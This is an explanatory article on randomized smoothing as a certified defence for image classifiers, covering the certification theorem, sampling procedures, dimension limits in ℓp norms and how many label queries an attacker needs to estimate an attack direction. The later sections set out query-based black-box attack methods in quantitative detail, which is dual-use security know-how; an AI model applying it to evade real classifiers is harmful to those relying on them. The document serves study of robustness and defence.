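# How noisy queries reveal attack directions against randomized-smoothing classifiers

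## Randomized smoothing and what an attacker can observe

An attacker can usually make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Many early defences were training methods that withstood the attacks of the time, but most failed against stronger ones. In response, researchers developed certified defences, which prove for a given input that no perturbation shorter than a computed length changes the label.

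Randomized smoothing is one of the most widely used certified defences. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. Its answers to queries can carry information about the decision boundary, the surface where the returned label changes. An attacker who collects enough answers around an input may learn the attack direction, the direction in which the shortest step changes the label. How fast the attacker learns it depends on what the system returns.

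### The smoothing theorem

Let f be the base classifier. It can be any function that takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (three per pixel for a colour image), and returns one label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The defender chooses σ, the smoothing noise, and keeps it the same for all inputs. Each label that f gives to one noisy copy counts as a vote. Write p_A for the probability that a vote goes to the most likely label, A, and p_B for the probability that it goes to the runner-up, B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A at every point closer to x than

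R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each coordinate. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of R could change a single colour value by a little over half its range. If the attacker instead spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, each would move by about 0.0015, less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale.

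The radius R grows much faster as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases R from 0.58 to 0.77. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this adds about as much radius as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. There is no radius when p_A is below one half. Increasing σ also enlarges R, but only while f can still recognise the input under the noise.

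### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The theorem assumes nothing about f, and the two-class proof shows why it doesn't need to. The defender knows that f gives class A at least a share p_A of the votes around x, and wants to be sure that A still gets more than half of the votes around x + δ, for a fixed perturbation δ. The proof therefore considers the worst-case f, which gives A a share p_A of the votes around x and as few votes as possible around x + δ.

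To build it, give the label A to the points that are common under noise centred on x and rare under noise centred on x + δ, starting with the most lopsided and stopping when they add up to p_A. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart. For two Gaussians of equal width, how lopsided a point is depends only on how far it lies along δ. The worst f therefore labels a half-space A and everything else B, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

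f*(x′) = A if δ·(x′ − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A), and B otherwise.

That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the centre of the noise by δ straight towards the boundary shortens this distance by ‖δ‖, so A's share of the votes drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the certified radius.

The same construction shows why nobody can improve the bound from the vote probabilities alone. The half-space classifier produces the observed votes at x, and its smoothed version answers B as soon as δ is longer than R. A defender who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out that f is this classifier. Cohen and colleagues' second theorem states that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier fits the votes but has a smoothed version that changes its answer. If the real f has a flat boundary, then g and f are the same classifier and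 R is the true distance to that boundary. A real network has a curved boundary, and its smoothed version may well keep answering A beyond R.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so practical systems estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures, one for predicting the class and one for certifying that the prediction is robust.

PREDICT draws n votes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split as uneven as the one between the top two labels. If the test rules that out at error level α, PREDICT returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes, all for A or B, it needs a split of at least 67–33 to return a label. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g's true answer is at most α. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2019 system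 with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images at n = 100, 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000.

CERTIFY has to produce a radius as well, and it works in two stages:

1. It draws a small batch of votes (100 in the 2019 experiments) and takes the leading label as its guess for A.
2. It draws a much larger fresh batch (n = 100,000), counts the k votes for A, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound exceeds one half it returns A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If not, it abstains.

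The fresh batch matters because reusing the votes that picked the winner would bias the estimate of its probability upward. The lower confidence bound is deliberately pessimistic, and over repeated runs it exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) writes as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. CERTIFY then counts every vote not for A as a vote for B, which can only make the radius smaller.

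In the worked example, suppose 99% of the votes go to A. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57, just under the ideal 0.58. With 99 votes out of 100, the bound falls to about 0.911 and the radius to 0.34. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 here.

The certificate is therefore probabilistic. At α = 0.001, CERTIFY has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g's answer changes. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, argues that even this rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee. That seems a fair objection when a single certificate must never fail, though a defender can reduce α by collecting more votes.

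Collecting many votes takes a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics card, and *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for certifying 50,000 images that way at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A PREDICT answer with n = 100 took 0.15 seconds. A deployed system therefore has good reason to answer everyday queries with few votes, and every query an attacker sends makes the defender run the network n times.

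### Certified accuracy in 2019 and 2025

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. In 2019, a smoothed classifier with 67% accuracy on ImageNet without any attack reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The best certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 19%. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time.

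Much of the progress since then has come from better base classifiers, while the theorem has stayed the same. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise vector for an ImageNet-sized image has a length of about 97, while the certified radius is 0.58. A network trained only on clean photographs performs badly under that much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Later groups put a denoiser in front of the classifier or built denoising into it. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* and reached 64.0% at radius 0.5, using 500 test images and 100,000 votes per image, as in 2019.

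Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 79% accuracy on clean images. They denoise each noisy copy with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) and train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. They used 10,000 votes per image but tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error is about four percentage points. The 64% figure is the cleaner comparison with 2019. By either figure, smoothing now certifies well over half of ImageNet at this radius, up from just under half.

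Researchers have also applied smoothing beyond image recognition. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies it to language models that flag malicious network traffic, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to predicting the paths of nearby vehicles for self-driving cars. *Cert-LAS* (2026) applies it to watermarks that prove who owns an image generator, with the noise added to a model's parameters.

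### What comes back from a query

What an attacker can observe depends on the interface. Under label-only access, the system returns only the majority label or an abstention. A system that draws a single noisy copy to save money returns one random vote. Other systems also return the vote shares or the certified radius. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients without querying the system.

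The worked example shows how much the first three differ. Suppose there are two labels and a flat boundary, σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99, so the boundary is 0.58 from x. The attacker queries x and then a second point 0.1 closer to the boundary.

| What the system returns | At x | 0.1 closer to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label from 100 votes | A | A |
| One random vote | B in 1.0% of queries | B in 2.7% of queries |
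| Vote count out of 100,000 | about 99,000 for A | about 97,300 for A |
| Radius, from exact vote probabilities | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A step of 0.1 parallel to the boundary would change nothing in any row, and an attacker wants to detect this difference between directions. The vote count reveals it immediately, because chance moves a count of 99,000 by only about 30. The radius gives the same information, since anyone who knows σ can convert R back into p_A = Φ(R/σ). Single votes reveal the difference slowly, because the attacker needs roughly 500 queries at each of the two points before the gap between 1.0% and 2.7% is two standard errors from zero.

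The majority label reveals nothing here, because the majority of 100 votes is almost never wrong at either point. Voting averages out the noise that makes a single vote informative. Attackers who see only the label therefore have to work close to the boundary, where the majority starts to vary between queries. Abstentions help them find it. In this example, PREDICT with 100 votes abstains on about half of queries once p_A has fallen to 0.67, about 0.11 from the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than R can make PREDICT abstain at a high rate even though g's ideal answer has not changed.

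*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a threat model in which the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the clean input, but must choose a perturbation before the system draws fresh noise for that query. This white-box access lets the attacker estimate how p_A changes in every direction by drawing their own noise, without querying the system. Cohen and colleagues ran a gradient attack of this sort on their ImageNet classifier. It found a label-changing perturbation within 1.5R for 17% of the correctly classified and certified images, and within 2R for 53%. The experiment cannot show whether the true boundary often lies well beyond R or the attack missed closer label-changing perturbations.

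The theorem guarantees that no perturbation δ shorter than R changes g's prediction, whether the attacker guessed δ, computed it from the weights or worked it out from a million queries. This guarantee applies to the ideal classifier g with the true vote probabilities; the sampled procedure can fail in other ways. Queries can, however, make it easier to find successful perturbations just outside R. If the boundary is flat, the shortest successful perturbation is only just longer than R, so an attacker who can see the radius already knows how far to go and lacks only the direction.

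## Random noise near a flat boundary in high dimension

Knowing the distance to the boundary is of little use without the direction, because in high dimension almost every direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary. In the worked example at ImageNet size, d = 150,528. As before, σ = 0.25 and the flat boundary lies 0.58 from x, so 99% of votes go to A.

### The length and direction of the noise

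Each coordinate of the noise vector ε is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ, so its square has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. The squared length of ε is the sum of d such squares, so it has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d), which are 9,408 and 34 in the example. The length itself is about σ√d = 97.0, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 = 0.18 that does not grow with d. In the example, nearly all noisy copies of the image therefore lie within about half a unit of a sphere of radius 97 around it.

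Very little of that length points towards the boundary. Let w be the unit vector in the attack direction. The component of the noise along w is w₁ε₁ + … + w_dε_d. Variances of independent variables add, so this component has variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²) = σ² and standard deviation σ, or 0.25, regardless of w's direction or the size of d. A vote goes to B only if the component exceeds 0.58, or 2.33 standard deviations, which happens 1% of the time. Almost all of the 97 lies in the 150,527 directions perpendicular to w, where movement doesn't affect the label.

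The typical alignment between a noise vector and the attack direction w is 0.25/97, or about 0.0026, which equals 1/√d. The angle between them therefore typically differs from 90° by about 0.15°. The calculation doesn't depend on w being an attack direction, so any two randomly chosen directions are also nearly perpendicular.

A step in a direction with alignment C has to be 0.58/C long to reach the boundary. That is 0.58 in the attack direction and about 225 in a random direction with the typical alignment. A step of 225 would ruin the photograph, since an all-black image and an all-white one are only 388 apart. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it.

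| | d = 3 | d = 3,072 (32 × 32 colour image) | d = 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Step needed in the attack direction | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Typical noise length, σ√d | 0.43 | 13.9 | 97 |
| Typical alignment of a random direction, 1/√d | 0.58 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Step needed at that alignment | 1.0 | 32 | 225 |

Even a noise vector that produces a vote for B is a poor guide to the attack direction. On average, it moves the image 0.67 towards the boundary and 97 sideways, so its alignment with the attack direction is only 0.007. An attacker has to combine many such vectors to get a useful estimate of that direction.

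### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry offers an explanation of why adversarial perturbations exist at all. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the fact that image classifiers make some mistakes on noisy images. If a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of x, its nearest error lies at a distance of exactly

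−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, the formula again gives 0.58. It matches the certified radius because μ is 1 − p_A. But the certified radius is a distance within which g's prediction cannot change, whatever f is. Ford and colleagues' formula gives the distance to the nearest error of f, and it holds only if the boundary is flat.

If the boundary isn't flat, an error rate of 1% hardly constrains the distance from x to the nearest error. A tiny part of the error region could lie right next to x. Or the boundary could be a sphere centred on x, with only the longest 1% of noise vectors falling outside it, in which case the nearest error would be 97.4 away. Only experiments can show whether the distance for real networks is close to the flat boundary's 0.58.

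Ford and colleagues ran such experiments on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. For each test image they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in whatever direction most increases the network's loss. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be at a distance of 2.33 times the noise level, and for most images the search found an error close to that distance. This held for networks trained normally and for those trained on noisy images. The largest departure was in a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images, where errors were further away than predicted. The search can overestimate the distance because it may miss closer errors, and it stopped at a distance of 1.

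The flat formula can be much further off for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts the nearest error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle label succeeded at 0.189, which is reasonably close. An attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A handwritten-digit network adversarially trained on MNIST did not follow the relation. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was worse under noise. Its accuracy at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its boundary being far from flat.

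They also give a result that does not require a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than to x. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if f mislabels at least a share μ of the noisy copies, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is because, among all regions containing a given share of the noise, a half-space gains the least additional noise when it expands by a fixed distance in every direction. In the worked example, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.58 of a point labelled B, whatever the shape of the boundary. The inequality does not limit the distance from x to such a point, and x is about 97 away from those copies.

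The formula also shows that a large radius requires a very low error rate. Even at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for a flat boundary to be more than 5 away from x.

### Random and adversarial perturbations of aeroplanes and cats

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random and adversarial perturbations. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained a small network on each. They illustrate the aeroplanes-against-cats problem most fully, and the network for that problem labelled 95.2% of test images correctly.

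For each correctly labelled image, they computed the gradient of the network's loss and tried 256 step sizes in that direction, up to a length of 5. They defined the size of the attack as the length of the shortest step that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations and applied them to every image whose label the attack had changed, scaling them to one, two, five and ten times the size of that image's attack.

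| Perturbation | Test images with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack (average length 1.2) | 86% of correctly labelled images |
| 2,000 random perturbations, same length | 0.06% of attackable images |
| 2,000 random perturbations, 2 times as long | 0.06% |
| 2,000 random perturbations, 5 times as long | 4.6% |
| 2,000 random perturbations, 10 times as long | 32% |

The random rows count an image if even one of the 2,000 perturbations changed its label, so they overstate how often a single random perturbation works. The figure of 0.06% represents one image. In two examples from Sutton and colleagues, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack changed the label of a cat image in 83 of 2,000 trials and of an aeroplane image in 4 of 2,000.

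Their explanation starts from a flat boundary at a distance s from x. Suppose the perturbation comes from anywhere in a ball of radius r around x, with every point equally likely. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and the cap fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(r² − s²). Volume scales with the d-th power of the radius, so the chance of landing in the cap is at most

½(1 − s²/r²)^(d/2).

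If r is ten times s, the bound is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and below 10⁻³²⁸ for an ImageNet-sized image.

The measured rates are far higher than this. If the cat-and-aeroplane boundary were flat and as far away as the gradient attack suggests, 2,000 random perturbations of ten times the attack's length would almost never change a label, yet they did so for a third of the images. One possible reason is that the attack tried only one direction and so overestimated the distance. The cat's 83 changed labels would fit a flat boundary 0.61 away, whereas the attack needed a step of 1.94; for the aeroplane, the figures are 0.20 and 0.39. The boundary may also be curved, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Label changes were rarer in higher dimension, as expected for a flat boundary. On two standard ImageNet networks, random perturbations ten times the attack's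 length changed the label of only 2.5% and 1.4% of attackable images, although a change to any of 999 other labels would have counted.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that defences which certify robustness with random noise need exponentially many samples in high dimension. This seems wrong for randomized smoothing. Their bound shrinks exponentially only if the length of the perturbation stays fixed as d grows, but smoothing fixes the noise per coordinate, so the length grows with √d. With r = 97 and s = 0.58, their formula gives a bound of about 3% at ImageNet size, and the true figure is 1%. CERTIFY also doesn't need to find a label-changing perturbation, because it only estimates p_A. The conclusion does apply to anyone searching for adversarial perturbations by trying random ones of similar length.

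Their account requires a gap between the classes. They also analyse the case without one, in which two classes fill the halves of a ball and meet along the flat face. In high dimension, most points in each half lie about 1/√d from the face, and a random perturbation of fixed length moves a point towards it by a similar amount. Random perturbations therefore change a steady share of labels however large d becomes. If a fixed gap separates the halves, that share falls to zero as d grows.

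The two groups disagree about whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors further away on average. Sutton and colleagues found that it barely changed how many images they could attack, and that heavy noise greatly reduced accuracy. They may disagree partly because of what they measured. Sutton and colleagues' main count includes any image with a successful step of up to 5, so it would miss an increase in the required step from 0.5 to 1. Successful attacks did take longer steps after training with heavier noise, but Sutton and colleagues suspected that this was because the less accurate networks mislabelled the easiest targets from the start, which removed them from the count.

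### Why certificates shrink in other norms

The ℓ2 norm measures a perturbation by its straight-line length. Many attacks are instead limited in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓp norms for p between 2 and ∞, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), give more weight to the largest changes as p increases.

An attacker who may change every value by up to t does best to change each one by t in whichever direction leads towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat, this moves the image towards it by t(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The sum is largest, at √d, when all the coordinates of w have equal magnitude. An ℓ2 radius of 0.58 therefore guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.58/√d per value, or about 0.4 of one grey level on the 0–255 scale. A randomly oriented flat boundary is almost as vulnerable, since the sum is then about 0.8√d and the attack succeeds with changes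 of about half a grey level.

Researchers often test defences against changes of 8 grey levels. At ImageNet size, such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 12.2. To certify a radius of that length with 99% of votes for A, Gaussian smoothing would need σ = 5.2, more than five times the full range of a pixel value.

Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would give natural guarantees in other norms. Three groups showed in 2020 that for p > 2 this runs into a limit. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution at all, but ask for a guarantee that works for every base classifier. The guarantee is that the label stays the same within an ℓp distance r whenever the top two vote shares differ by more than γ. They proved that at least 99% of the coordinates must then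 have a noise variance of at least a constant times

d^(1−2/p) · r²(1 − γ)/γ².

At p = 2 the dimension drops out. For ℓ∞ the variance has to grow in proportion to d.

The proof depends on whether an observer could distinguish the noise from the same noise shifted by a perturbation. If so, the observer's test could serve as a base classifier whose smoothed version changes its answer under that perturbation. The noise must therefore make every permitted shift hard to detect. For ℓ∞, these include at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts, each with an ℓ2 length of at least r√(d/2). The noise must spread widely along all of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared spreads add up.

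The theorem is more useful for showing how the required noise grows with dimension than for calculating how much is needed. For changes of 8 grey levels at ImageNet size and γ = 0.5, its explicit constant requires typical noise of only about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18. Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. They tested the predicted scaling by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raising σ in proportion. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar at all three sizes. At the original size they certified 62.6% of images against changes of 2 grey levels, so the limit leaves room for useful certificates on small images.

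Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume more about the noise and get a sharper bound. Every coordinate must have independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ, and the certificate may use only the top two vote probabilities. The largest ℓp radius that anyone can certify is then at most

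σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2−1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

Their proof again uses a flat boundary. The base classifier adds up all the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. Changing every value by t shifts the total by td, while the noise spreads it by only σ√d, so a t of around σ/√d is enough to change the answer. In the worked example, the bound is about 1.2 grey levels. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.4, so other noise of this kind could certify at most about three times as much.

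Whether the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks for larger images depends on how much noise they tolerate. Cohen and colleagues had argued that a high-resolution image holds the same information in more pixels, and that averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise. If σ could grow with √d without reducing accuracy, the ℓ∞ radius would stay constant. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, since the larger versions had larger certificates at σ = 0.12. They regard that comparison as artificial because people usually use high-resolution images for harder tasks. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 radius did not grow substantially, so the ℓ∞ radius shrank by nearly a factor of seven, the factor by which √d increased.

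Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, point out that a need for large noise does not by itself rule out classification. They therefore add an accuracy condition, which requires that some classifier can still distinguish, after smoothing, any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm. Under this condition, vote probabilities alone cannot give useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of the order of 1/√d or more, whatever the noise distribution. The condition looks rather strong for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it weak. It covers two photographs that differ in a single pixel value, which an animal classifier does not need to tell apart. The argument from resolution therefore still holds for tasks that depend on large shapes, though the ImageNet comparison suggests it does not help much in practice.

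Yang and colleagues also name two ways around the limit: collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote probabilities, or using noise whose distribution changes with the input. Kumar and colleagues recommended input-dependent smoothing too, but *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that varying σ between inputs creates its own dimension problem, because the length of the noise is so concentrated. At ImageNet size, raising σ by 1% lengthens the noise from 97.0 to 98.0, an increase of more than five times the spread of 0.18. A worst-case base classifier could change its output based on length alone, so σ can vary only very slightly between nearby inputs.

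Later research has mostly sought extra information. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses certificates that use such information. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists sampling from two noise distributions as a possible remedy, but notes that few researchers had tackled the problem.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the certified radius also shrinks in the ℓ2 norm as d grows, but this does not follow for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The paper cites a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues that bounds the ℓ2 radius by 5/√d times the radius of a ball holding roughly a share p_A of the noise. The radius of that ball is close to σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the bound is about 5σ for any large image, or 1.25 in the worked example.

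## Finding the attack direction by averaging noisy answers

Each noise vector that produces a vote for B points only slightly towards the boundary, and its components in other directions are random. If an attacker adds up many of these vectors, the components towards the boundary accumulate and the random ones largely cancel.

The attacker picks a query point z and draws q noise vectors u₁, …, u_q, each with d independent standard normal coordinates. For each vector they query z + βuᵢ, where β is the probe noise, and record yᵢ = +1 if the answer is B and −1 if it is A. Their estimate of the attack direction is the average

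û = (y₁u₁ + … + y_q u_q)/q.

If there are more than two labels, +1 can stand for any label other than A, or for one particular label the attacker wants. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) traces this estimator to work from 1982. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), an attack that needs only labels, scales all the noise vectors to the same length, which makes almost no difference in high dimension.

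### Four probes in two dimensions

Suppose d = 2 and the boundary is a vertical line through z, with B on the right, so the attack direction points straight right. Four probes might go as follows.

| Noise vector | Answer | Vector times answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.2) | B (+1) | (0.5, 1.2) |
| (−0.9, 0.7) | A (−1) | (0.9, −0.7) |
| (1.1, −0.3) | B (+1) | (1.1, −0.3) |
| (−0.3, −0.8) | A (−1) | (0.3, 0.8) |

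The average of the last column is (0.7, 0.25), which points 20° away from the attack direction, so C = 0.94. The answer depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, so multiplying each probe by its answer makes every first coordinate positive. The second coordinate doesn't affect the answer and stays random. With more probes, the first coordinate of the average approaches the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) or about 0.80, and the second shrinks towards zero like 1/√q.

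In d dimensions there is still only one coordinate of the first kind, and there are d − 1 of the second.

### Stein's identity

The average also has a meaning for boundaries of any shape. Let H(z) be the mean answer around z, that is, the share of noisy copies labelled B minus the share labelled A. Stein's identity states that

∇H(z) = E[y u]/β,

where E is the average over the attacker's noise. The expected value of û is therefore β∇H(z), which points in the direction in which B's share grows fastest.

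To see why, we can write H(z) as a sum over all points v, weighting the label at v by the density of the noise at v. Moving z changes only the weights, and for Gaussian noise a small step h multiplies the weight of v by about 1 + h·(v − z)/β². Since v − z is βu, the rate of change of H is the average of the answer times u/β. This doesn't require differentiating the classifier, so it works for a classifier that returns only labels.

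If the attacker sees individual votes and knows the noise used for each one, they can set z = x and β = σ. H is then 1 − 2p_A, and û estimates the direction in which the vote probability p_A falls fastest. The defender's noise is usually hidden, so the attacker has to add their own.

### The alignment formula

For a flat boundary at distance s from z, B's share is Φ(−s/β), and differentiating it gives the mean of û. It points exactly along the attack direction and has length

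α = √(2/π) · exp(−s²/(2β²)).

This α is the signal strength and is unrelated to CERTIFY's error level. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) gives the same expression, but its main text multiplies the distance by β in the exponent, while its proof divides by β.

Every sideways coordinate of û is a mean of q standard normal variables, because an independent ±1 does not alter the distribution of a symmetric variable. Each has a standard deviation of 1/√q, so together the d − 1 of them have a length of about √((d − 1)/q). The alignment is the part along the attack direction divided by the total length:

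C ≈ α/√(α² + (d − 1)/q) = 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(qα²)).

Solved for the number of queries, this is

q ≈ (C²/(1 − C²)) · (d − 1)/α².

Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, give the exact mean squared error of the average. At a flat boundary it is (d − 0.64)/q, so the approximation is nearly exact for images. They also stress that a statistician can compute the estimate without knowing how the answers depend on the hidden direction. An attacker can therefore compute û without knowing s, α or σ.

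The query counts that follow are calculated from this formula, mostly for the worked example, not measured. At the boundary, s = 0 and α² = 2/π, so reaching C = 0.5 takes about 1,600 queries for a 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072) and about 79,000 for an ImageNet-size 224 × 224 one (d = 150,528). For the larger image, each sideways coordinate of the average has shrunk to about 0.004, but all 150,527 together still have a length of 1.4, compared with 0.8 in the attack direction. The number of queries needed is proportional to d and rises steeply as C approaches 1, with C = 0.9 taking about a million queries for the larger image.

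In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) analysed a version with probes at right angles to one another and put the alignment from 100 queries on ImageNet-sized inputs at about 0.02, close to the formula's 0.021. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that methods that estimate the direction this way typically need many queries.

### Starting away from the boundary

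An attacker who stays at x, where 99% of noisy copies get the label A, learns much more slowly. With β = 0.25 and s = 0.58, α drops from 0.80 to 0.053, and reaching C = 0.5 takes about 18 million queries for ImageNet-sized inputs.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* avoids most of these queries by subtracting the mean answer from each yᵢ before multiplying. Without this step, 99% of the answers are −1, so the sum consists mainly of noise vectors that all carry the same sign and reveal very little. The mean here is −0.98, so each A now counts as −0.02 and each B as +1.98. The expected direction stays the same because the noise vectors average to zero, but the variance of each sideways coordinate falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, of its earlier value. The number of queries needed drops from 18 million to about 0.7 million. Only about 7,000 of those return B, and these carry nearly all the information.

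Moving to the boundary first takes even fewer queries. If the attacker has any image that the system labels B, the straight line from it to x must cross the boundary, and a binary search finds the crossing in a few dozen queries when the answers are reliable. The search does not have to be exact. With the mean subtracted, an estimate made one β away from the boundary needs about 45% more queries than one made on it, and an estimate made two β away needs almost five times as many.

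Larger probes also help. Doubling β to 0.5 at x reduces the 0.7 million to about 0.13 million, because far more probes cross the boundary. On a perfectly flat boundary, an attacker could keep enlarging β until the starting distance no longer mattered.

### Noise the defender adds and hides

A smoothed classifier adds noise that the attacker doesn't see. If the system returns single votes, the base classifier receives z + βu + σv, where v is the defender's fresh noise. At a flat boundary through z, the vote depends on the sign of βu_w + σv_w, where u_w and v_w are the components along the attack direction. The hidden part sometimes reverses the answer. This reduces α by the factor β/√(β² + σ²), and the number of queries for a given alignment rises by the factor

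1 + σ²/β².

The attack needs only twice as many queries when the probe noise is as large as the smoothing noise, but 101 times as many when the probe noise is a tenth of that size.

Now suppose the system returns the majority of n votes. When the attacker's noise moves the input a small distance t past the boundary, B's expected share rises above one half by about t/(σ√(2π)), while chance moves the observed share by about 1/(2√n). The majority therefore behaves like a single vote with hidden noise of only σ√(π/(2n)), and the cost factor becomes roughly

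1 + πσ²/(2nβ²).

| Probe noise | Single votes | Majority of 100 | Majority of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = σ | 158,000 | 80,000 | 79,000 |
| β = σ/10 | 8.0 million | 203,000 | 79,000 |
| β = σ/100 | 790 million | 12 million | 91,000 |

These are the calculated numbers of queries needed for C = 0.5 at a flat boundary with d = 150,528. The extra votes a defender collects to make the prediction reliable also make each answer more useful to an attacker at the boundary. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) raises this objection to smoothing in one sentence, saying that majority predictions help the attacker estimate gradients more accurately.

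Majority answers reduce the number of queries the attacker needs, but by these formulas they never reduce the total number of votes, since each answer takes n votes. With β = σ/10, the attacker needs either 8 million single votes or 203,000 majority answers, which require the defender to compute 20 million votes. An attacker who pays per query therefore prefers majority answers.

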